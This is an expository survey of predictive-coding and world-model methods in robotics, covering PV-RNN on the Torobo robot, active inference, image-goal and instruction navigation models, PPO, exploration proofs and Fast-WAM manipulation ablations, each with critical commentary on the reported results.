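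PV-RNN mixes the two senses of "predictive coding". It adjusts its state to reduce prediction errors, much like Rao and Ballard's circuit, but it uses backpropagation to carry those errors, both in training and while the robot is acting.

Experimenters usually fix $w$ in advance. In *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing*, Oyama, Sawada and Tani (2026) instead let a humanoid robot called Torobo switch between a high and a low value while a person moved its arms. The network averages its error over the last 100 steps, and is likely to switch to the low value when the average is large and back to the high value when it is small.

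With the low value, the network's account of the recent past was closer to what the robot had sensed, as the formula guarantees. The network also predicted the person's next movements more accurately, and there was less torque between the robot and the person. In the least structured of the three tasks, the network could fit the recent past well and still mispredict what the person did next. The researchers chose the two values and the switching rule by hand, and one of the researchers acted as the person in the experiment.

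In *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots*, Fukushima and Tani (2026) used PV-RNN to teach the robot Torobo to pick up a cylinder and return it to the centre of its workspace. Torobo had ten lessons, each a single 65-second episode. The network ran ten times a second and made 50 rounds of correction over a ten-second window before each step. In one condition, the tutor guided a passive robot through the task. In the other, the robot acted on its own predictions after the first lesson, and the tutor corrected it when necessary.

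After the lessons, the robot that had acted for itself succeeded in 90% of unassisted trials, and the passively guided robot in 10%. When the researchers tightened the permitted error from about 6.5 to 4.4 centimetres, the rates were 77% and 10%. Each rate comes from 30 trials, ten for each of three sets of lessons. Fukushima and Tani attribute the difference to the active robot's own habits, which shaped every new lesson and so made the lessons more consistent and easier to learn, whereas the tutor moved the passive robot differently from lesson to lesson. The tutor was one of the experimenters, whose expectations may have affected the teaching, but the researchers report that the advantage also appeared with an AI tutor.

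### Planning by the same process

Error regression finds latent states that explain the past. Matsumoto and Tani (2020), in *Goal-Directed Planning for Habituated Agents by Active Inference*, used a version of it to find latent states that lead to a goal. With $x_1$ as the present situation and $x_T$ as the desired one, the planner minimises

$$\lVert x_1 - \hat{x}_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert x_T - \hat{x}_T \rVert^2 + w \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big)$$

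Nothing specifies what should happen in between, so the divergence term fills it in with movements like those in the training data. The plan is the sequence of joint angles that the network predicts along the way.

Matsumoto and Tani tested this on a simulated arm with a gripper, which had to pick up one of two blocks and place it on one of two discs. The network learned from 120 trajectories, using joint angles and the coordinates of the gripper and blocks rather than images. They compared it with a network that had randomness only at the start, like the group's earlier designs, and with a forward model whose planner searched directly over sequences of joint positions.

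| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PV-RNN, intermediate $w$ | 86.0% |
| PV-RNN, high $w$ | 60.5% |
| PV-RNN, low $w$ | 51.5% |
| Random starting state only | 68.0% |
| Forward model | 0.0% |

The forward model predicted the next step almost as well as the others when it received the real movements. Matsumoto and Tani think it failed at planning because its search had no limits, so the planner could combine joint positions into improbable movements that only seemed to reach the goal. A forward model trained on a narrow set of good trajectories has little basis for judging such movements, as Gaggar and colleagues' experiments also suggest. The comparison therefore favours planners that stay close to their training data, but it does not rule out forward models, because a learned policy could limit their search too.

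PV-RNN's lead over the network with a random starting state depends on $w$. Only the intermediate value of $w$ gave a result above 68%, and Matsumoto and Tani found that value by trial and error.

Staying close to the training data also limits what the planner can do. In a simpler test, a simulated agent learned paths that forked left or right. When Matsumoto and Tani then set goals midway between the two learned areas, the planned paths turned left at the fork and missed the goals.

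Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference*, applied the method to the robot Torobo, with the network planning while the robot acted. At every step, the network fits its latent states to the recent past and adjusts the future ones toward the goal. The training data were 120 trajectories of grasping an object and placing it on a platform, and 80 of grasping it and swinging it up and down. A separate vision program tracked the object with the head camera, and the network received only the head's two angles. In ten placing trials, the object ended up about 10% of the data range off target, which would be roughly four centimetres if that range was the full width of the platform.

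The same network can also infer another person's goal. While Torobo watched, an experimenter moved the object as the robot would have. The network identified swinging in all five trials and placing in three of five.

### Language and action

*Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) describes a robot arm whose goal is given as a sentence, such as "put red on green". The network predicts 64 × 64 video and the arm's joint angles, and a PV-RNN links the two. A language network represents each sentence as a vector of ten numbers. An extra loss trains the PV-RNN to predict the same ten numbers throughout the corresponding movement, so that the sentence and the movement share a code.

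The researchers recorded 400 sequences, ten for each combination of five block colours and eight verb phrases. They withheld some combinations from training and then asked for plans to carry them out. They repeated the experiment with smaller vocabularies.

| Combinations in training | Plan error, new block positions | Plan error, new combinations | Correct sentence for a new combination |
|---|---|---|---|
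| 32 of 40 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 71% |
| 16 of 40 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 52% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 59% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.041 | 0.123 | 41% |

The last column shows how often the network produced the right sentence after watching a movement. Errors on new positions barely change, while errors on new combinations fall as the network learns more colours and verbs and a larger share of their combinations. The larger sets also supply more recordings, but this cannot fully explain the drop, because training on 16 of the 40 combinations gave a larger error than training on 12 of 15.

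The plan error is an average over the predicted video and joint angles, not a success rate. In most of the failures, the network confused the block's colour or the action, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues note that such a plan can still have a modest average error. They never ran the plans on the robot. Computing a plan took several minutes, and a one-pixel error can put the gripper several centimetres off.

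The network learned from recordings of a robot arm moving blocks under the control of a hand-written program. OIST's press release on the study, *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, compares the network to a toddler who learns what "red" means by interacting with many red objects, but the network didn't control the arm during learning.

### Active predictive coding

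PV-RNN can have fast lower layers and slow upper layers, but it still plans one long sequence. Active predictive coding, which Rao and colleagues introduced in 2022, divides planning among levels. Each level has one network for state transitions and another for actions, and the higher level uses hypernetworks to generate the weights of the two networks below it. *Active Sensing with Predictive Coding and Uncertainty Minimization* (2023) describes this as the framework's focus.

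Suppose the corridor robot has to reach the lift, 60 steps away, and has four possible moves at each step. There are $4^{60}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{36}$. If a higher level picks among four actions that each last 20 steps, such as "go to the end of this corridor", it has only $4^3 = 64$ sequences to compare. Once it has picked one, it creates a lower-level policy for walking down that corridor and a transition model that predicts the result of each step there.

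*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) describes active predictive coding as a theory of the cortex, inspired by the similar architecture of cortical areas that do very different jobs. Implementations have learned where to look in an image, how objects divide into parts, and how to navigate by hierarchical planning. These results show that the design is flexible, but they are weak evidence that the cortex uses it.

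### The dark-room objection

An agent that is meant to avoid surprise could seemingly do so by sitting in a dark, silent room, where it can predict everything.

The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the agent expects. Adams and colleagues describe free energy minimisation as the way organisms keep themselves within physiological bounds. An animal that expects to be warm and fed would be very surprised to starve in the dark.

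The corridor robot can stay in an unlit storeroom, where its pictures have no surprise, or patrol the building, where they have 2 bits. Its model also assigns a probability of 0.99 to having a charged battery. The storeroom has no dock, so staying there leads to a flat battery and a surprise of $-\log_2 0.01 \approx 6.6$ bits. Patrolling keeps the battery charged and gives a total surprise of about 2 bits, so the robot patrols. If the designer changes 0.99 to 0.5, the total surprise is 1 bit in the storeroom and 3 bits on patrol, so the robot stays in the storeroom.

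Critics object that an expectation like this is a reward under another name. The mathematics supports them. Any reward $r(x)$ can become an expectation by setting

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{Z} \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\log p(x) = -r(x) + \log Z$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The least surprising outcome is then the one with the highest reward. Defenders can still say that the expectations come from an animal's body and evolutionary history, but that explains where the reward comes from and does not remove it.

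In the Tani group's work, the experimenter sets the goal and the robots learn habits from a tutor's demonstrations. These habits alone did not make the robots efficient. Matsumoto and colleagues trained a simulated agent on short and long routes to the same places, and it planned the short route about half the time, matching the proportion in its training data. They raised this above 90% by adding an explicit penalty for travel time to the free energy.

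### Exploring for information

The reply about warmth and food does not explain why an agent would look for something new when its needs are met. Taniguchi and colleagues point out that exploring an uncertain part of the world leads to unpredictable observations, which seems to conflict with minimising surprise. Active inference deals with this by choosing actions through a different quantity, expected free energy. For a planned action $a$, with preferences $C$,

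$$G(a) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid x, a)\,\|\,q(z \mid a))\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid C)\big]}_{\text{preferred observations}}$$

The information term measures how much the agent expects an observation to change its estimate of the state. Suppose the corridor robot assigns equal probability to being on the second or third floor. Reading the floor number beside the lift would give it one bit of information, and walking along another identical corridor would give it none. Watching the leaves through the window would also give it none, because their movement does not depend on the floor. But the robot cannot predict that movement, so if it only sought prediction errors, it could stay at the window indefinitely.

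Tani's group has also let robots explore on their own. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), combining curiosity with a drive for varied movements improved learning.

In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) separated the search for information from the search for reward. Their simulated agent moved through a branching maze of 127 places with water at one dead end. Its network predicted the next place and the chance of a reward there. The agent normally chose the move with the highest expected information gain, but at each step, with probability $p$, it switched to heading for the predicted reward until it got there.

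Agents that only explored learned the maze's connections best, and places at similar depths had similar latent states. But they had no reason to go back to the water, so they took a long time to reach it. Agents reached it fastest with $p$ between about 0.025 and 0.05. Agents that switched much more often did worse, because they headed for the reward before they had learned where it was.

Shilova and colleagues also trained the network on the paths of real, thirsty mice in the same maze. Paths from mice that explored widely produced better-organised latent states than those from mice that kept to a few routes. Because these are the network's states, they show what can be learned from a mouse's path, not what the mouse's brain learned. The network also receives the identity of each place as an input, so it doesn't have to tell apart places that look the same.

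## How joint prediction is used to navigate and plan

A robot that predicts well still has to choose a path. Engineers often test this ability with image-goal navigation, in which the robot must reach the place where a given photograph was taken. Some systems predict the results of many candidate paths and search for the best one. Others generate a path and the views along it together. Still others feed the latent state to a policy that learns by trial and error.

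### Searching with a forward model

Navigation World Models (NWM), which Bar, Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, is a forward model that generates the camera's next view. To choose movements, Bar and colleagues search with the cross-entropy method, which starts with a broad guess and narrows it:

1. Draw a set of candidate action sequences at random, with each number in the sequence coming from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
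2. Run the forward model on every candidate to get the view at its end.
3. Score each of these views by its similarity to the goal photograph.
4. Keep the $K$ best candidates, discard the rest, and fit a new bell curve to the ones that remain.
5. Repeat with the new curve, then carry out the start of the best sequence and search again from the new view.

For one number in the sequence, with kept values $m_1, \dots, m_K$, the fourth step is

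$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_k m_k, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (m_k - \mu)^2$$

Suppose the corridor robot only has to choose how far to turn, and the photograph shows what it would see after turning 30 degrees to the right. The search starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 40, and draws turns of −60, −35, −20, −5, 10, 25, 45 and 70 degrees. The three turns whose predicted views best match the photograph are 25, 45 and 10. Their mean is 26.7 and their standard deviation is 14.3, so most of the next draws fall much closer to 30. If the best three are then 28, 33 and 36, the mean moves to 32.3 and the standard deviation shrinks to 3.3.

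A real path of eight movements has 24 numbers to find, because each movement has a forward, a sideways and a turning component, and the model has to generate pictures for every candidate path. *NavWAM* (Azuma, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) timed NWM on one workstation graphics card. A search took 234 seconds with 120 candidates and 26 seconds with eight. The accuracy of the chosen paths hardly changed between eight candidates and 120, and fell slightly at 240. More candidates should help a search find a better-scoring path, so this suggests that accuracy was limited by the quality of the predicted pictures or of the score.

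Searching over learned features avoids generating pictures. Tran, Martín-Martín and Grauman (2026), in *EgoExo-WM*, plan this way for a whole human body. Their forward model takes 69 numbers per step, three for the movement of the body's centre and three for the rotation of each of 22 joints, and predicts the features of the next first-person view. Given candidate movement sequences $i = 1, \dots, N$ and the goal photograph's features $z_g$, the planner picks the sequence with the lowest cost

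$$C^{(i)} = \lVert z^{(i)}_{t+H} - z_g \rVert^2$$

where $z^{(i)}_{t+H}$ is the predicted state after $H$ steps. First-person video with accurate body poses is scarce, so Tran and colleagues convert third-person video. They estimate the person's 3D motion, use it to generate the view from the person's own eyes, and train on the pair. They added converted clips from cooking and other instructional videos to about 200 hours of real first-person recordings, and report that this improved both the predictions and the plans.

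### When the best score belongs to the wrong path

These planners assume that a future that looks like the goal is close to the goal. This assumption fails when different places look alike, a problem called perceptual aliasing. If the photograph shows the lift lobby on the third floor and the robot is on the second, a short trip to the second-floor lobby produces a nearly perfect match. The assumption also fails when the right path leads away from the goal at first. A robot that can see its dock through a window in a locked door has to move away from the dock to reach it, and its view becomes less like the photograph as it does.

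Jun, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026), in *How You Move Tells What You'll Do*, measured how badly the assumption can fail. In their task, a model sees clips of the start and end of an activity, filmed with a head-mounted camera, and has to name the actions in between. They used V-JEPA 2.1 to turn clips into features and trained a predictor to fill in the missing ones. A version that received the true path of the wearer's head was much more accurate than one that received no information about movement, at every plan length from three to eight actions. They then withheld the true path from the more accurate version and used the cross-entropy method to search for a head path whose predicted end matched the goal clip. The search did worse at every length than the version that ignored movement.

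The predictor was the same in both cases, so the harm came from the search and its score. Distances between clips show why the score was misleading:

| Pair of clips | Mean distance between features |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring moments, same recording | 0.171 |
| Distant moments, same recording | 0.205 |
| Same action, different recordings | 0.256 |
| Random pair from different recordings | 0.369 |

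Two clips from the same kitchen are closer together than two clips of people cutting carrots in different kitchens. Distance to the goal therefore mostly measures whether the scene is the same, and nearly every candidate shares the goal's scene. Across 2,000 recorded paths for each plan length, the distance explained 0.3% of the variation in how accurately the model named the actions. Real activities also often do not approach the goal steadily. About half of the four-action sequences moved closer to the goal clip at every step, but only three of the 2,000 eight-action sequences did.

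This result carries over only partly to a robot that has to reach a place. Features that group clips by scene are poor indicators of which action a person is performing, but they could indicate location reasonably well. The detour problem and the problem of choosing among paths that end in the same room apply in both settings.

Jun and colleagues replaced the search with a system called TrajPilot. It retrieves 64 recorded head paths with similar starts and ends, predicts the actions that would go with each, and uses a trained scorer to pick one or fall back on the prediction without movement. It also predicts in a space where features with similar action descriptions lie close together. For plans of eight actions, it named 24.7% of the middle actions correctly, compared with 15.1% without movement and 34.4% with the true head path. The feature space, the source of candidates and the scorer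 all changed at once, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most.

The forward model can also cause failures. Recordings of robot walks contain few attempts to walk through a glass door. If the search tests such a path, the model may keep enlarging the scene ahead, as usual, and generate a convincing view from the far side. That view could match the photograph better than any view the robot can reach. Matsumoto and Tani's unlimited search on a simulated arm probably failed for a similar reason. A learned motion forecast is one way to limit the search.

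### One network for the path and the views

Azuma and colleagues' NavWAM generates the path directly. It adapts Cosmos Predict2, a video model with two billion parameters, and treats navigation as completing a sequence of nine frames. Four are given: a blank frame that the video format requires, the robot's position and heading, the goal photograph and the current view. The network generates the other five by removing noise from them together. These contain the next four movements, the future position, two future views and a number between 0 and 1 for progress toward the goal. To fit the movements into a video model, the designers copy their values across a whole frame and average the frame to read them back.

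The loss weights errors in the movement frame five times as heavily as errors in the other frames, because the pictures would otherwise dominate it. Half of the training examples hide the movements to teach the network to act, a quarter supply them to train it as a forward model, and the rest train it to judge progress. The robot uses only the acting mode. It carries out four movements, takes a new picture and runs the network again.

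Azuma and colleagues trained NavWAM first on 185,000 simulated trajectories in 802 scanned buildings, then on about 14,200 recordings from real robots. NavWAM took 0.21 seconds per decision, about a thousandth of the time NWM needed with 120 candidates. On 30 recorded episodes from the Go Stanford dataset, NavWAM's path error over eight steps was 0.192, compared with about 0.45 for NWM. Extra training on other Go Stanford recordings accounted for a factor of about 1.7 in this roughly 2.3-fold difference.

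On a wheeled robot in an office, a storage room, a meeting room and a hallway, NavWAM reached the goal in 19 of 24 episodes. OmniVLA, a seven-billion-parameter policy that outputs movements without predicting views, succeeded in 14, and NWM in 4. The 95% confidence intervals for NavWAM (59.5% to 90.8%) and OmniVLA (38.8% to 75.5%) overlap, so the trial does not establish that NavWAM is better than a direct policy. NavWAM clearly outperformed NWM, but NWM's predicted images also broke down on this robot's camera. The trial is therefore better evidence of how well each model handled a new camera and building than of how well search works in general.

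The ablations test the role of observation prediction from both sides. Azuma and colleagues trained versions of the network on different targets and measured path error on the same 30 episodes:

| What the network learned to predict | Error over 4 steps | Error over 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Views only, with a search over 120 candidates | 0.326 | 0.569 |
| Views, movements and positions | 0.107 | 0.287 |
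| Movements, positions and progress | 0.090 | 0.262 |
| All of them | 0.076 | 0.192 |

Predicting views without movements produced by far the worst paths. Adding view prediction to a network that already predicted everything else cut the error over eight steps by 27%. Adding progress prediction to a network that already predicted views, movements and positions cut it by 33%, so learning to judge progress mattered about as much as learning to predict the view. These estimates are rough because they come from only thirty episodes.

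The progress number replaces visual similarity as the measure of how near the goal is. For the real recordings, its training target decreases in proportion to the straight-line distance to the end of the trajectory, so a dock five metres away through a wall counts as close even if it is twenty metres away by corridor. For the simulated buildings, the target uses the shortest walkable distance, which avoids this problem.

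### Keeping a short search

*NavWM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned motion forecast with a small search. Its 1.5-billion-parameter network takes the last four views, the current view and the goal photograph, and proposes several paths at once. To keep the proposals varied, the researchers grouped the endpoints of recorded paths into a set of typical targets. The network estimates how likely each target is, adjusts the target's position, and draws a path to it. It then generates the views along each path, and the planner keeps the path whose views best fit the goal. At a T-junction, for example, such a network can propose both turns and generate the views along each.

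Mei and colleagues trained the network in two stages on four robot datasets. It also learned to predict depth and the outlines of objects in the coming views. In the first stage, the view generator learned from paths that robots had taken. When the robot acts, however, the generator receives paths that the network proposed, which contain errors. In the second stage, they therefore froze the rest of the network and trained the generator on proposed paths.

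In environments similar to those in training, NavWM ended within half a metre of the goal in 72% of trials, and in a new off-road dataset it did so in 44%. The corresponding rates for NWM, which ranked proposals from a separate policy, were 58% and 23%. When NavWM picked one of its own proposals at random, it succeeded in 63% of trials in the familiar environments, so using imagined views to choose added about nine percentage points. The benefit grew with the number of proposals up to about seven and then levelled off.

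A separate ablation removed parts of the training and tested the network without using imagined views to choose a path. The error was 0.513 when the network learned only to propose paths, 0.338 when it also learned to predict views, and 0.254 when depth and outlines were added. But in another test in the same paper, on the same two datasets, the full network's error was 0.85 without planning and 0.36 with it. These figures cannot all describe the same measurement, so the size of the planner's effect is uncertain.

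### Errors that build up over a rollout

NavWM's trials start with one real view. The network then alternates between choosing movements and predicting the resulting views, for 43 steps on average, without receiving another real image. This is a harsh test of a world model because every mistake becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

If a robot takes 25-centimetre steps and its imagined heading gains one degree of error to the left at each step, the heading is wrong by 43 degrees after 43 steps. The robot has then travelled less than eleven metres, but its position estimate is off by about four metres. If the one-degree errors fall randomly to the left or right, many cancel, but the typical sideways error is still about 0.7 metres. Both errors exceed the half-metre limit.

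A robot in a building can correct itself by looking again, as NavWAM does after every four movements, but this helps only if the network can interpret the new view. In one failed episode, NavWAM's predictions matched the robot's camera for the first eight steps. Then the robot turned too far to the left, probably because of wheel friction, so its self-motion no longer matched the action and the camera view differed from the prediction. The network then predicted an inconsistent future and generated movements to fit it, and the robot hit an obstacle. Generating movements and views together keeps them consistent, but it also means that a bad prediction of the future can lead to a bad movement.

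### Prediction that stops when the robot acts

Navigation by instruction is a different test. The robot receives a sentence such as "go past the sofa and stop at the second door" and chooses among moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *FutureNav*, start from a vision-language model, a network that takes text and pictures together. Theirs has four billion parameters. They add features from VGGT, a frozen network that describes the 3D layout of a scene, and train the whole on four objectives:

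- **Action policy.** Choose the next action from the instruction and the views so far.
- **Forward dynamics.** Predict the layout features of the next view from the current state and the action.
- **Inverse dynamics.** Infer the last action from the views before and after it.
- **Future generation.** Predict the next view's layout features without being told the action.

These are the four factors in the two products of the chain rule, and one network learns them as separate outputs. After training, the robot uses only the action policy, so the other three outputs do not add to the running time.

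The main test, R2R-CE, has 1,839 routes through scanned buildings that the network has not seen. Trained only on about 2.4 million examples from expert routes, the network had the following success rates:

| Objectives | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Action policy only | 50.1% |
| With inverse dynamics | 50.8% |
| With future generation | 51.6% |
| With forward dynamics | 53.0% |
| All four | 55.1% |

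With this many routes, the standard error of each success rate is about 1.2 points, so the gain from all four objectives is probably real, but the gain from inverse dynamics alone could be due to chance. Forward dynamics helped most, as expected from the T-junction example.

The choice of features mattered even more than the choice of objectives. Predicting the future helped much more when the target described the shape of the space. Replacing the layout features with those of a compressing autoencoder gave a success rate of 51.0%, hardly better than without any prediction, and DINO features gave 51.8%. With about ten million further examples, the network's success rate rose to about 65%.

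*AstraNav-World* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a vision-language model, with three billion parameters, and adds a video generator with five billion. The vision-language model reads the instruction and the views from three cameras. Its output guides both the video generator and a policy that produces five steps of movement. In the strongest version, the policy is a diffusion model linked to the generator so that each can adjust to the other as they remove noise. The training data are routes for the same instruction benchmarks and for finding named objects, all in simulated copies of real buildings.

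This version succeeded in 67.9% of trials on R2R-CE, 72.9% on a related benchmark with longer instructions, and 45.7% when searching for objects. Without the video generator, success on R2R-CE was 66.5%. That 1.4-point gap, on 1,839 routes, is about as large as the standard error of the difference, so it is weak evidence that predicting video helped. Chen and colleagues call it a qualitative leap, and point out that enlarging the vision-language model from three to seven billion parameters added only 0.1 points. The generator also improved success on their two other benchmarks, which makes a small real benefit more likely.

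Generating video at every step would be too slow for a robot. The researchers switched off the links between video and policy in half of the training examples so that the policy could work alone. While the robot is moving, the system generates video only every tenth step. On 100 routes, this made the system up to 6.7 times faster with almost no change in success rate, though that is too few routes to detect a change of one or two percentage points. A simpler version of the policy that never generates video when acting still reached a 67.2% success rate.

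The table below compares the main ablations. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the two path errors come from different datasets and AstraNav-World uses three cameras while FutureNav uses one.

| System | Measure | Without predicting observations | With predicting observations | Views generated while acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavWAM | Path error (lower is better) | 0.262 | 0.192 | Two per decision |
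| NavWM | Path error (lower is better) | 0.513 | 0.338 | Along every proposed path |
| FutureNav | Success rate | 50.1% | 55.1% | None |
| AstraNav-World | Success rate | 66.5% | 67.9% | Every tenth step |

Predicting observations improved every system. In FutureNav, the whole gain came from training, since the robot never imagined future views while it moved. Fast-WAM applies the same approach to robot arms. NavWM provides the best evidence that imagining views at test time helps further. Unlike the others, it uses the imagined views to choose among paths. A robot that generates a single path can compare its imagined view only with the goal.

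### A policy that learns on the latent state

Gornet proposes keeping the map separate from the policy. A network first learns to predict observations, and its latent state $x_t$ then becomes the input to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Unlike a policy that receives only the current image, this policy can act differently in the two identical red rooms.

The simplest way to plan on a map is value iteration. Every place gets a value $V$, which starts at zero, and the algorithm repeatedly updates it from the best neighbouring place:

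$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward for taking action $a$ at place $s$, $P$ is the probability of ending up at $s'$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If entering the dock earns 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the place next to the dock gets a value of 10, the one before it 9 and the one before that 8.1. The robot then walks toward higher values. If the map wrongly joins two floors, the values spread through the false connection, and the robot heads for a door that does not exist.

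For networks, Gornet uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agent acts for a while with its current policy. A second network estimates $V(x_t)$, the total reward to expect from each latent state, and the algorithm calculates how much better things went than expected:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

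The advantage $A_t$ adds up the surprises that followed an action, and the setting $\lambda$ controls how far ahead it looks. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, within limits. With $\rho_t$ as the new probability of the action divided by the old one, it maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

Suppose the robot turned right at the T-junction with probability 0.5, found its dock, and the advantage was 2. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, raising the probability to 0.6 makes $\rho_t$ equal to 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it to 0.9 also gives 2.4, so going past 0.6 in one round of training doesn't improve the objective. The limit prevents a few lucky episodes from drastically changing the policy.

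Gornet writes that planning on the map needs far less experience than planning on raw observations. The thesis reports no experiments that test this claim or use the exploration method described below. The Minecraft and humanoid networks learned representations, but no policy used them to navigate.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability* (2025), Kuo, Hou and colleagues added modules that learn by prediction to meta-reinforcement learning agents, which practise on many related tasks so that their memory can adapt quickly to a new one. With these modules, the agents' latent states came closer to the ideal summary of what they could know from their observations. In tasks where the agent had to seek out information, only the agents with the modules learned the best policy. These results are independent evidence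 for training a policy on a predictive state, but they do not test Gornet's network or its spatial map.

### Exploring from the edge of the map

A map helps the agent plan only within the area it has visited. Gornet's exploration method treats the building as a graph, with places as nodes and possible steps as edges, and repeats four stages. First, the agent collects a sequence of observations and actions. Second, the predictive network recovers a map of the area the agent has visited. Third, the algorithm finds the frontier, the known places with at least one untried exit. Fourth, the agent plans a route to the frontier and takes an untried exit.

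Gornet proves that this ends after at most one round per edge, provided that the graph is finite, that the agent can get from any place to any other, and that the recovered map is exact. Let $E_k$ be the set of edges explored after round $k$, and $M$ the number of edges in the building. As long as a frontier exists, the map contains a route to it, and taking the untried exit adds at least one edge, so

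$$|E_0| < |E_1| < |E_2| < \dots \le M$$

When no frontier remains, the map is complete, because a missing edge would leave some visited place with an untried exit, and that place would still be on the frontier. A ring of five rooms with steps in both directions has ten edges, so exploring it takes at most ten rounds. In each round, the route to the frontier can take up to $n - 1$ steps in a map of $n$ places, and trying the exit takes one more. Exploring all $M$ edges therefore takes at most $nM$ steps, or 50 in the ring.

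The weak point is the exact map, which Gornet takes from the mapping theorem, because the theorem does not cover places that look alike. Suppose the agent can only walk clockwise around the ring of red, green, red, blue and yellow rooms, starting in the first red room. After two steps it has seen red, green, red. A two-room map, in which red leads to green and green leads back to red, fits that record perfectly. The agent has tried every exit on this map, so it stops exploring and never finds the blue and yellow rooms. To continue, it would have to allow for the possibility that the second red room is a different one and test the exit again.

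For environments too large to list place by place, Gornet replaces the graph search with learned exploration. The agent keeps an archive of latent states that it has visited rarely or that the network predicts badly. It returns to one of them by replaying the movements that led there before, then explores from it with a policy that also receives a random code $z$, called a skill. A second network $q$ tries to work out the code from the resulting path $\tau$, and the policy earns the reward

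$$r = \log q(z \mid \tau) - \log p(z)$$

With four equally likely codes, the reward is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ when the code can be identified with certainty from the path, and 0 when the path carries no information about the code. The policy therefore learns to go somewhere different for each code, which takes the agent through doorways that random walking would seldom find.

The proof no longer applies to this version, and parts of the method are better suited to a simulator than to a building. Replaying old movements works if every command has the same effect each time, but the corridor robot's feet slip, and small differences add up on the way back to the frontier. Prediction error is also an unreliable sign of unexplored territory, because the robot could keep returning to the window, where the moving leaves are hard to predict.

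## What joint training adds in robot manipulation

The navigation systems benefited from learning to predict observations, but their cameras, training data and designs all differed. Robot arms allow a more controlled test, because researchers can build several versions of one network, each with a different part switched off, and run them all on the same simulated tasks.

World action models learn to predict both future camera images and the robot's actions. The main alternative is vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained on images and text and usually learn only to output actions. Predicting images could help a robot arm in two ways. Suppose the arm has to close a drawer, and the handle of a mug sticks out over the drawer's edge. First, a network that has learned to predict video has had to represent such handles, because a drawer stops when it hits one. Its latent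 state therefore probably contains the handle's position when it chooses an action. This benefit comes from training and requires no extra computation afterwards. Second, the network could use test-time imagination, generating the next second of video before the arm moves and using the predicted image of the jammed drawer to choose its actions. This takes computing time at every decision.

### Switching off the imagination

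*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated the two benefits. Its model adds a one-billion-parameter action network to Wan2.2, a pretrained video generator with five billion parameters. The combined network takes the current image and an instruction and outputs the next 32 actions. During training, it also learns to generate a nine-frame clip of the same period. Both parts learn by flow matching, and the loss is the action error plus a weighted video error.

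Fast-WAM predicts both future video and actions from the current image, but its action network has no access to the future video. When the robot acts, the model can therefore skip the future video without changing the action network's input. The video network processes the current image once, and the action network denoises the 32 actions in ten steps.

Yuan and colleagues compared this network with three variants. One generates video and actions together, another generates the video first and then the actions, and the third works like Fast-WAM but trains without the video loss. They tested all four on RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, and on 40 tasks from LIBERO.

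| Version | Video loss in training | Imagines while acting | RoboTwin success | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions together | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then actions | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video loss | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing the video loss lowered the score by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO. Removing imagination changed the score by about one point, raising it on one benchmark and lowering it on the other. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may help mainly by improving the network's representations.

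On RoboTwin, the version that generates video and actions together has nearly the same overall average as Fast-WAM, but the gap is large on three tasks. On opening a microwave, pressing a stapler and placing a can in a basket, it averaged 32%, compared with 72% for Fast-WAM. On the other 47 tasks, it averaged 94.3%, compared with 93.1%. This small lead is not evidence that imagination helps, because leaving out a version's worst tasks raises its average.

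Tests on a real towel-folding robot gave a similar result. After training on 60 hours of demonstrations, the version without the video loss succeeded in only 10% of trials. The version that generates video first had the highest success rate of the four, but it took 810 milliseconds per decision, while Fast-WAM took 190 and finished folding sooner. The best policy overall was $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model that had already trained on a large amount of robot data.

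### Scenes and tasks outside the training data

LIBERO scores are near 100%, which leaves little room for imagination to help. In 2,000 trials, Fast-WAM failed 48 times and the version that generates video and actions together failed 30 times. RoboTwin leaves more room, and half of its tests randomise the scene, but the training data included about 500 demonstrations of each task in scenes randomised the same way. So neither benchmark shows how the models perform in conditions that differ from training.

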